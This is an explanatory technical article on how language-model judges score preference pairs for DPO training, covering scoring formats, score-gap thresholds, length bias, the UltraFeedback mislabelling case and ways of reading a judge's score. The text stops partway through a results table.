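# Language models as judges of preference pairs: scoring scales, score-gap thresholds and known biases

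## What does it mean for a language model to score a preference pair?

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a response labelled "chosen" and a worse response labelled "rejected". Chatbot developers use such pairs to train a language model, called the policy, after it has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The aim is to move it towards the answers people prefer. At first people supplied the labels. Now another language model, called the judge, often does this, typically by scoring each response, say from 1 to 10, and the response with the higher score becomes the chosen one.

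The obvious alternative to preference pairs is to collect good answers and train the policy to imitate them. Developers do this too, in an earlier step called supervised fine-tuning, but expert answers are expensive to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that it is often easier to get people to compare two responses. Imitation also doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, give the example of a summary, where inventing a fact is a major error and missing the right synonym is a minor one. A preference pair includes a rejected response, so the policy can also be trained to move away from bad answers.

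Another reason to compare summaries instead of grading them is that their quality depends on coherence, faithfulness and conciseness all at once. Amini and colleagues note that this makes absolute grades hard to collect from people. That difficulty is slightly awkward for current practice, because a judge that grades responses one at a time does the task that researchers had avoided giving to human raters.

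### From human raters to judges

The switch to labels from a language model began with *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model to label harmlessness. They gave the model a conversation, two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as a request to pick the less harmful response. They then turned the probabilities it assigned to the two letters into a label. Their training data contained 182,831 comparisons labeled this way and 135,296 labeled by people.

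*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested AI labels directly against human ones, which that earlier work had not done. The researchers used a general-purpose model from Google's PaLM 2 family as the labeller, trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels, then asked people to compare the results. On summarisation, evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy to a baseline trained only with supervised fine-tuning in 71% of cases, and the human-labelled policy to the same baseline in 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-labelled policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled one. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. These results cover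 three tasks and models that are now old, but the lower cost alone explains much of the later use of AI labels. In the same year, *UltraFeedback* (2023) supplied a large dataset of AI ratings that many later projects built on.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, describes the change as replacing a human's probability of preferring one response with a model's. It then matters how closely the model's preferences match people's and how its bias affects the training that follows. Human labels are imperfect too, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists some of their faults: preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular on complex material, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

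A judge also differs from a reward model, the older automatic substitute for a human rater. To build a reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and train the whole on preference pairs until better responses get higher numbers. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes this as the standard design. A judge needs no such training. It is a general language model with a prompt that asks for a grade, and it usually writes the grade out as text, sometimes after an explanation. (Some papers call it a "generative reward model", which invites confusion.)

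A developer can change a judge's criteria in a minute by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model learns its criteria from training data and has to be retrained to change them. The drawback, according to *JudgeStealer* (2026), is that the judge's output can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness in how the model picks words.

It is unclear whether reward models or prompted judges make better labellers. Lambert reports that judges tend to trail reward models on tests built for reward models. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that ranking holds for the policies trained on their labels. They had a leading reward model and a prompted judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, score four responses per prompt, built preference pairs from each set of scores, and trained the same kind of policy on each set of pairs. The reward model scored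 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against the judge's 84.0, but the policy trained on the judge's pairs scored 1.4 points higher on average across the benchmarks. This is a single comparison with a small difference, and the judge was much larger (70 billion parameters against 27 billion), so it does not show that judges are better in general. But it suggests that a high score on a reward-model test is a poor guide to how useful a model's labels will be.

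### One prompt, four responses

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D. The developer wants to turn them into preference pairs.

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response at a time and gives it a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt, in which the judge first explains its reasoning and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Scoring four responses takes four calls to the judge, which might return 9 for A, 7 for B, 7 for C and 4 for D.

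The score gap of a pair is the judge's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The gap is 5 for A over D, 2 for A over B, and 3 for B over D. B and C are tied, meaning they respond to the same prompt and received the same score, but they may not be equally good in every respect. B might be accurate but short on detail, while C is more detailed but has a small error, and a single score can't show that difference.

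In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two responses together and either scores both or names the better one. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt of the second kind, which allows three verdicts: the first response, the second, or a tie. Pairwise scoring is closer to what human raters did, but the number of calls grows faster as responses are added. Four responses make six pairs, which take twelve calls if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Lee and colleagues used both orders because the order had affected their labeller's judgments. A verdict without scores also gives no score gap, so it could show that A beats both B and D but not by how much.

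### What the training loss does with a pair

The usual account of preferences goes back to a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality, its reward, and that the better response wins a comparison more often the further ahead it is:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

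Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to that prompt, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the reward of $y_1$ is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it.

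A given difference in Bradley-Terry reward always corresponds to the same win rate, but a given difference in a judge's scores may not. Asking a judge for a number from 1 to 10 doesn't ensure that a response scored 9 beats one scored 7 in 88% of comparisons, as it would if the scores were rewards in this formula.

The older training method used the formula in two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where the policy started. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. For the policy that best solves this penalised problem, the reward of a response can be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is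 the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
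- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the method holds the policy to the reference model.

The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely response $y$ has become since training began. The loss falls when the chosen response's ratio rises relative to the rejected response's. The difference inside $\sigma$ is the implicit margin.

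The judge's scores do not appear in this expression. The dataset holds only a prompt, a winner and a loser, so the training example "A over D" would be the same if the judge had given D a 1 instead of a 4. A over D has a score gap of 5 and A over B has a gap of 2, but both pairs have the same loss at the first training step. The policy and the reference model are identical then, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and each pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The losses may differ later, because DPO puts less weight on a pair as the policy's own margin on it grows. That margin depends on the policy's probabilities, not on the judge's gap.

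*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different way. It defines a general loss that pulls the policy's margin towards a target gap taken from a reward model, and shows that plain DPO is the special case in which the target is infinite for every pair. On that reading, DPO pushes the margin between A and B up without limit, just as it does between A and D, however small the difference the judge found between A and B.

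Some variants use the size of the score gap. Amini and colleagues subtract an offset inside $\sigma$ that grows with the gap, so a clearly better response needs a larger margin over the other before the loss gets small. With an offset of zero, their method is the same as DPO. Meta used a similar term when training Llama 2's reward model, and Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains. He says the most common practice is still to reduce ratings to chosen and rejected and discard the rest.

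### What is left for the filter

Under plain DPO, then, a judge's scores can affect the policy in only two ways. They settle which response gets which label, and they settle whether the pair enters the dataset at all. The second decision belongs to a filter that the developer sets, and its main control is the gap threshold, the smallest score gap at which the developer keeps a pair for training. For the four responses it works out like this:

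| Pair | Scores | Score gap | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 9, 4 | 5 | keep | keep | keep |
| B over D | 7, 4 | 3 | keep | keep | drop |
| C over D | 7, 4 | 3 | keep | keep | drop |
| A over B | 9, 7 | 2 | keep | drop | drop |
| A over C | 9, 7 | 2 | keep | drop | drop |
| B and C | 7, 7 | 0 (tie) | drop | drop | drop |

Any threshold above zero excludes the tie, which plain DPO could not properly handle anyway. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the method requires a clear winner and loser in every pair, and that the Bradley-Terry formula has no third outcome.

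Many developers apply the threshold only to the pair formed by the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, not to all six pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes using this method for helpfulness data, with four responses per prompt, scores from 1 to 10 and a minimum gap of 2. In the example here, this method keeps only A over D.

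If the developer does use every pair, changing the threshold affects what the policy learns as well as how many pairs it trains on. At a threshold of 2, the policy trains on five pairs, and in two of them a decent response loses to a better one. At a threshold of 3, those two pairs are gone and D is the rejected response in all the others, so the policy learns only to avoid the worst response.

The cut-off also means that a small error in a score can decide whether a pair is kept. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate the same responses ten times each, and found that one rating in five, often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score. If B scores 8 on a second run, its gap to A shrinks from 2 to 1, and a threshold of 2 removes the pair from the training data. If B scores 6 instead, the gap grows to 3, but the pair stays and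 DPO treats it exactly as before.

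## How do scores become training examples?

Setting the gap threshold is one step in turning scores into training examples. The developer also has to decide which model writes the responses, which two responses form a pair, and which pairs to drop for reasons other than the gap. Projects make these choices very differently, even when they start from the same scores.

### LLM-jp-4 from start to finish

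The LLM-jp-4 project, mentioned above for its minimum gap of 2, has published its whole procedure. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe these steps:

1. Draw prompts at random, mostly from the data for supervised fine-tuning, and add one set of prompts about safety.
2. Have the policy write four responses to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Have a judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, score each response. For most prompts it gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, which covers usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. For the safety prompts it gives a whole number from 1 to 5 for safety.
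4. Label the highest-scoring response chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected.
5. Keep a helpfulness pair only if the chosen response scored above 6 and the gap is at least 2. Keep a safety pair only if the chosen response scored above 3 and the gap is at least 1.
6. Drop the pair if one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

Step 5 includes a score floor, which requires the chosen response to score at least 7. A gap threshold alone treats scores of 4 and 2 like scores of 9 and 7, but a pair with scores of 4 and 2 would train the policy to prefer one poor answer to another.

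The safety scale is shorter, so its thresholds are not as loose as they look. A gap of 1 covers 25% of the range from 1 to 5, while a gap of 2 covers 22% of the range from 1 to 10.

The length limit exists because judges tend to favour long answers. In the sky example, the pair that prefers A to D easily passes the floor and the gap threshold. But suppose A is 300 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and D is 180. A is then 1.67 times as long as D, which exceeds the limit, so the pair is discarded. The recipe as described doesn't replace it with another pair, so the prompt produces no training example.

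LLM-jp-4 comes in two sizes, and each model wrote its own responses, so there are two datasets. The smaller model's dataset has 154,561 pairs and the larger model's has 144,131. Safety pairs make up less than 1% of each, with 1,193 in one and 1,327 in the other.

The number of pairs also depends on how long the model reasons, which the developers set to low, medium or high. One source of mathematics prompts gave the smaller model 5,000 pairs at low effort, 5,000 at medium and only 874 at high. The round numbers suggest a cap of 5,000. At high effort, the model probably solved most of the problems in all four attempts, so the scores bunched at the top. A filter based on score gaps tends to remove prompts that the model already handles well, along with those on which it always fails. The drop may also have occurred partly because longer responses failed the length rules more often.

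### The same rule with a different pool of responses

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe pairing the best response with the worst as the conventional practice for DPO data, but they question it. The gap between the two responses depends heavily on who or what wrote them.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one from a pool of models with very unequal abilities. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5 based on four aspects of quality. In the resulting 245,898 pairs, 86.5% of the chosen responses scored at least 4.9 and 96.7% of the rejected ones scored below 2. The average gap was 3.77 out of a possible 4.

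A threshold of 2 would cover half of that scale but remove only about 2% of the pairs, because the mix of models already produces large score gaps. When a single policy writes all four responses, as in LLM-jp-4, they are more alike and the threshold matters more.

Sampling more responses per prompt also widens the score gap, since the best of twenty tends to score higher than the best of four, and the worst of twenty tends to score lower than the worst of four. A recipe's threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many responses the developer sampled and from which models.

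### UltraFeedback's two kinds of score

Much of the work on pair selection goes back to the 2023 dataset *UltraFeedback*. *UltraFeedback* collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, it drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B. It also gave the models varying written principles to follow, so that their responses would differ more. This produced 255,864 responses.

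GPT-4 then judged the responses in two ways. In one, it gave each response separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The builders gave GPT-4 all four responses to a prompt together to stop its standards from shifting between calls. They also provided a written description of each score, and GPT-4 gave a reason for each score it assigned.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a later project with similar prompts, gives an example of such a description. For instruction-following, a score of 1 means the response is irrelevant, 2 means it addresses one aspect poorly, 4 means it has minor deviations, and 5 means it meets every requirement. This later version shows the judge one response at a time.

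In UltraFeedback's other round, GPT-4 acted as a tutor, reading each response alone and writing a critique with suggestions for improvement and an overall score at the end. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduces the closing instruction, which defines only the two ends of the 1 to 10 scale, "where 1 is the worst and 10 is the best".

Each response had four aspect scores and one overall score, and a developer could build pairs from either kind of score. UltraFeedback compared them by training two reward models that differed only in which scores they used. Averaged across four test sets, the model trained on aspect scores agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time, and the model trained on overall scores 69.9%. Most of that difference came from one test set, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%.

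The builders suggest that judging separate aspects is more precise and that seeing four responses together keeps the judge consistent. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because the two kinds of score differ in both ways and also in scale. The overall scores also turned out to have another problem.

### Zephyr, Notus and the false tens

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used UltraFeedback to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO and no human labels. The model scored higher than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench, a test that GPT-4 grades. The result made both the method and the dataset popular.

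For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one. The rejected one was picked at random from the other three, instead of always being the worst, to make the pairs more varied and the training task harder. The released dataset has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

It is unclear which score Zephyr used to pick the winning response. The Zephyr paper describes the chosen response as the one with the highest mean score, which suggests an average over the aspects. Argilla, a data-annotation company that examined the released data, reports that Zephyr used the overall score from the critiques instead.

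Argilla found the problem by sorting the examples by the score of the chosen response and reading the ones at the top. Some responses had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. Argilla's staff first identified hundreds of these cases and later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples.

That is a small part of the dataset, but Zephyr's rule is very sensitive to this kind of error. A response with a false 10 will outscore almost any other, so the rule is very likely to label it chosen. Suppose the judge's 4 for D in the sky example enters the data as a 10. D now has the top score, so the rule pairs it as the chosen response with A, B or C, and all three possible pairs are backwards.

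A gap threshold doesn't help much here. If the developer uses only pairs with a gap of at least 2 points, the threshold removes D over A, where the gap is 1. But it keeps D over B and D over C, which are both wrong, because D's false lead over B and C is 3 points. It also keeps A over B and A over C, which are still right.

A false low score does less damage under Zephyr's rule. If A's 9 became a 1, the rule would choose B or C, which are tied, and would reject A a third of the time. Otherwise it would prefer B or C to D, or pair B and C with each other. Best-against-worst selection is vulnerable to false low scores as well as false high ones, because a false 1 would make A the rejected response every time.

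Argilla ignored the overall scores and averaged the four aspect scores instead, which changed the chosen response in about half the cases. The 2,000 examples with false tens can account for changes in at most about 3% of the 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 must often have given its highest overall score and its highest average aspect score to different responses, or tied several responses for the highest score.

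Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, following the Zephyr recipe and changing only the preference data. The results were close:

| Benchmark | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (average) | 52.15 | 52.89 |

Notus leads Zephyr by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval, which also uses GPT-4 as its judge, but Tunstall and colleagues report an uncertainty of about one point for Zephyr's score. The leaderboard average isn't a clean comparison either, because it includes TruthfulQA, whose questions also appear among UltraFeedback's prompts.

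Changing half of the chosen responses made surprisingly little difference. Perhaps in many of these cases the two responses were about equally good, so it hardly mattered which one the policy learned to prefer. These benchmarks may also be too coarse to show the difference. Argilla adds that the Zephyr team ran its own experiment to validate the averaged ratings, but left open whether the overall scores would work better once corrected.

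### Four rules on one set of scores

The rules so far differ in how they treat responses with middling scores. The table applies four of these rules to the original scores in the sky example, where A has 9, B and C have 7, and D has 4.

| Rule | Pairs | Score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | 5 |
| Best against a random other | One of A over B, A over C, A over D | 2, 2 or 5 |
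| All pairs with a gap of at least 2 | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D, C over D | 2, 2, 5, 3, 3 |
| Two at random, kept if the gap is above 2 | A over D, B over D or C over D, or no pair | 5, 3 or 3 |

Pairing the best response with the worst leaves out B and C. Pairing the best with a random other response uses them only as rejected responses, so the policy learns that they are worse than A but never that they are better than D. When all pairs are used, B and C are each chosen once and rejected once. The average score gap is 3 under both of the last two rules, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

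Using all pairs also changes how much each prompt counts. Here one prompt supplies five training examples, but a prompt whose four responses all scored 8 supplies none. Unless the developer limits the number of pairs per prompt, prompts with widely spread scores will dominate the data.

The last rule in the table comes from *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese dataset of 1,006,949 pairs. *COIG-P* used eight language models to score the responses, drew two at random for each prompt, and kept the pair if their scores differed by more than 2, a threshold chosen after trying several others. In the sky example, this rule would discard half of the six possible pairs.

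LLM-jp-4 requires a gap of at least 2, while COIG-P requires a gap above 2. If the scores are whole numbers, COIG-P's rule requires a gap of at least 3, so A over B and A over C pass under LLM-jp-4's rule but fail under COIG-P's.

A developer can also have the judge give each pair a single score, for example a rating from 1 to 5 of how much better one response is than the other. This score replaces the score gap, and the developer applies the threshold to it.

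### Choosing pairs by more than one score

Aspect scores can show how the chosen response was better. *MAPES* (2026) trains separate specialists for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. It uses UltraFeedback's aspect scores to assign each pair to the aspect where the chosen response has the largest lead. If the chosen response leads by 2 points on honesty and 1 on helpfulness, for example, the pair goes to honesty. If it leads on none of the four, the method discards the pair, even though the overall preference favours that response.

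Developers can also pick the rejected response for a particular fault. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe scanned pages. Such models sometimes get stuck repeating the same text until they reach the length limit. The researchers used these outputs as the rejected examples in DPO, which cut their frequency by up to 87.6%, while transcription quality stayed the same or improved. The intended lesson for the policy is clearer in such a pair than in one the judge scored 7 and 5.

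In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combined several measures into a composite score to fix a problem with their models' reasoning. The two models were supposed to reason in Cantonese before answering, but after supervised fine-tuning the smaller one left out its reasoning in 64.5% of its responses.

For each of 60,850 prompts, the researchers had the model write four responses, two with ordinary instructions and two with instructions to be extremely detailed. They had expected the detailed responses to be better and had labelled them positive in advance. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, disagreed. For the smaller model, the ordinary response won on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, with ties on the rest. The researchers therefore let the scores decide. Their composite, written as a weighted sum, is

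$$S = 3q_{\text{overall}} + 3q_{\text{answer}} + 2q_{\text{reasoning}} + 2c + 1.5\log n_{\text{answer}} + 0.8\log n_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The three $q$ terms are the judge's scores for overall quality, completeness of the answer and completeness of the reasoning, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. The term $c$ comes from a separate language classifier and runs from 0 for Mandarin reasoning to 1 for Cantonese. The $n$ terms are lengths in characters. The judge also scored relevance, but that score is not part of the composite.

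The researchers kept a pair if the two composite scores differed by at least 1.0 and the chosen response had the longer final answer. If the top response failed the length test, they tried the next best. This yielded 12,204 pairs for the smaller model, from about a fifth of the prompts, and 14,679 for the larger one, from about a quarter.

Length strongly affects the composite score in this formula. One extra point from the judge for overall quality adds 0.75 to the composite. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the answer's length adds 1.04, which is enough to pass the threshold with no improvement in quality. In the larger model's pairs, the chosen answers averaged 1,861 tokens and the rejected ones 880.

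The training helped repair the models' reasoning. The smaller model's average on a set of Cantonese and English benchmarks rose from 48.99 to 59.18, recovering about half of what it had lost in supervised fine-tuning. The larger model's average rose from 61.90 to 64.17.

But the models also became worse at following the benchmark's simple instruction to reply with only the letter of the correct option. The share of replies that did so fell from 99% to 70% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.29 to 77.38 because the scoring program looked for the option letter at the start of each reply, and 29 of the model's 84 replies didn't begin with one.

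Cheng and colleagues blame the decline on their selection rule, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions. That is plausible, but the rule can't be the only cause because some of the decline came before DPO. LLM-jp-4 instead limits how much the two answers in a pair can differ in length, and it would reject any pair that differed as much as the average chosen and rejected answers in this dataset.

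## How should the judge be asked, and how is its number read?

Before applying the selection rules above, a developer chooses how to ask the judge for scores and how to read its answers. The first choice covers whether the judge sees one response or several, how detailed its instructions are, and whether it has to explain its judgment. The second arises because a language model gives every possible score a probability, and a developer can turn those probabilities into a single number in more than one way.

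In current practice, both the prompt and the reading of the score can be simple. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses the judge's whole-number score without adjusting it. The prompt lists the qualities to consider and adds one exclusion, that the judge shouldn't mark a response down for the length of the reasoning before it.

### Six prompts and one training recipe

Most studies of judge prompts only check how well the scores match human preferences. He et al. also trained a policy on the labels from each prompt. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The judge was the same Llama model as in their comparison with a reward model, and it scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained with plain DPO and used the same number of preference pairs for each prompt.

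The researchers tested six prompts. Five show the judge two responses at a time, so the judge scored each pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the scores. The table gives each policy's average over five benchmarks, rescaled to 100. GPT models grade three of the benchmarks (MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard), while LiveBench and the Eurus suite mostly check answers against known solutions. The last two columns repeat the experiment with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and with questions from *UltraFeedback* in place of ShareGPT conversations.

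| Prompt | What the judge does | Main test | Qwen judge | UltraFeedback questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Basic | Scores one response for overall quality | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Pair-Basic | Scores two responses | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Pair-Guided | Scores two, with a rough meaning for each band of scores | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Pair-Explained | Lists pros and cons, then scores two | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
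| Pair-Guided-Explained | Does both of these | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| Pair-Guided-Explained-Fine-Grained | Answers 4 to 7 yes-or-no questions written for the task, then scores two | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

(Three averages in the paper's appendix don't match the benchmark scores beside them. The table uses recalculated figures for those three.)

The untrained policy averaged 34.03, so most of the improvement comes from having preference data at all. The choice of prompt adds two or three points. The simplest prompt came first in all three settings and beat Pair-Basic on all five benchmarks each time. A further test with 14,000 pairs gave a similar gain, from 40.37 to 42.15. He et al. report no repeated training runs, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck.

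The evidence on criteria and explanations is much weaker. Pair-Explained was the best of the pairwise prompts in the first two settings and the second worst in the third. Only the fine-grained version ranked consistently, and it ranked last. He and colleagues think the checklist narrows what the judge considers. That seems plausible, since the prompt tells the judge to base its score on how many checklist questions it answered with "yes", and a response can pass them all and still be poor in a way they don't cover.

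The experiment used criteria and explanations only in pairwise prompts, so it can't show whether a pointwise prompt with a list of criteria, like LLM-jp-4's, does better or worse than one without criteria.

### One response or several in view

*UltraFeedback* instead recommends rating several responses at once. Its evidence is that aspect scores had a small advantage over overall scores, but this doesn't isolate the effect of rating responses together, and it comes from reward models rather than policies.

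A judge that scores one response at a time has nothing to compare it with, and may give 7 to two answers that it could easily have ranked side by side. If it sees both answers together, it will notice differences between them, including differences that don't matter.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured the second problem. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, and in 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Larger judges did not flip less often. In direct comparisons, Llama-3.3-70B flipped in 38% of cases and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters in 33%.

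In another of their tests, the judge had to assess only whether the answers followed the formatting instructions. Both answers followed all of them, so the right verdict was a tie. When the judge scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. Direct comparison produced a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option.

Separate scores may be steady partly because they are coarse. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its preference, but it would be useless for building pairs. Tripathi and colleagues note that their MT-Bench test measures how far a judge moves from its first verdict, not whether that verdict was right.

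Still, their result offers one explanation for the weaker policies in *AIR*. If comparison magnifies differences in style, pairwise labels will teach the policy more about style. *AIR* suggests instead that scoring two responses at once overloads the judge. Its experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Which format works better also depends on the strength of the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the formats by how often each judge picked the response that people preferred. On RewardBench, GPT-4o did so 90.5% of the time when it named the better of two responses and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, did better with separate scores, at 79.3% compared with 68.6% for naming the better response. Asking it to explain itself before naming a winner raised the 68.6%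 only to 74.2%. Perhaps comparing two responses is a harder task, and only a strong judge benefits from it.

That would fit the advice in *UltraFeedback*, whose judge was GPT-4. It fits less well with *AIR*, where pointwise scoring still did better with judges of 70 billion parameters or more. But one study counts correct preferences and the other tests trained policies, and the better format could differ between the two measures.

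The format hardly matters with very small judges. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) had 13 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer pick the best of four responses. The models were right 17.3% of the time with separate scores, 19.7% with pairwise comparisons and 21.0% when they ranked all four together. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. These models are poor judges in all three formats, though results below chance suggest that ties and unusable replies were part of the reason.

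### Three ways to read a score

Suppose the judge has read a response and is about to write its score. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives to score $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the allowed scores add up to 1. The three usual readings are

$$s_{\text{mode}} = \arg\max_k\, p_k, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \sum_k k\,p_k, \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

The mode is the most likely score. A developer gets it through greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable next token. The mean is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For the third reading, the developer asks the judge $N$ times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and averages the scores $S_1$ to $S_N$. If the judge writes only a number and the developer samples from its unmodified probabilities, this average approaches the mean as $N$ grows.

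In the sky example, responses B and C both scored 7. The judge's probabilities might have looked like this:

| Response | Score 5 | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.3 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.5 |

The judge's most likely score is the same for B and C, so greedy decoding reports a tie. The next most likely score is 8 for B, almost as probable as the top score, and 6 for C. The probability-weighted mean includes these and puts B ahead by 0.8. Averaging five sampled runs would usually put B ahead too, but about one time in twenty it would give a tie or the reverse order.

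*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports such a distribution from a real judge, which scored a reply to a request for a travel blog post on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge put 62% of the probability on 3 and 38% on 4, so the mode is 3 and the mean is 3.38.

Computing the mean from the judge's probabilities takes one call, but some commercial services don't provide those probabilities. Repeated runs work with any judge but require $N$ calls.

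Asking the judge for a decimal such as 3.8 makes its confidence harder to read, according to *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026). The model writes 3.8 as three tokens, "3", "." and "8", so its confidence in the score is spread over several decisions, and the probability of the first "3" covers every score from 3.0 to 3.9. The paper's method keeps whole-number scores and takes the expected value over them. The paper also argues that rounding does the most harm when the score is a reward that training tries to raise. The harm should be smaller with DPO, because the score only decides the labels and the filtering.

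Reading the score as a mean instead of the likeliest whole number also changes which pairs a gap threshold keeps. Suppose A's likeliest score is 9 but its mean is 8.8. With whole numbers, A leads both B and C by 2, and a threshold of 2 keeps both pairs. With means, A leads B by 1.5 and C by 2.3, so the same threshold drops the pair of A and B. A developer who switches to means has to choose the threshold again.

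### What the mean gains

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mode and the mean for four judges, on scores from 1 to 9 and on direct comparisons. A method earned one point for picking the response that people preferred and half a point for a tie. The mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. These are the results on RewardBench for pointwise scoring without explanations:

| Judge | Accuracy of mode | Accuracy of mean | Pairs the mode ties | Accuracy of mean on those ties |
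|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

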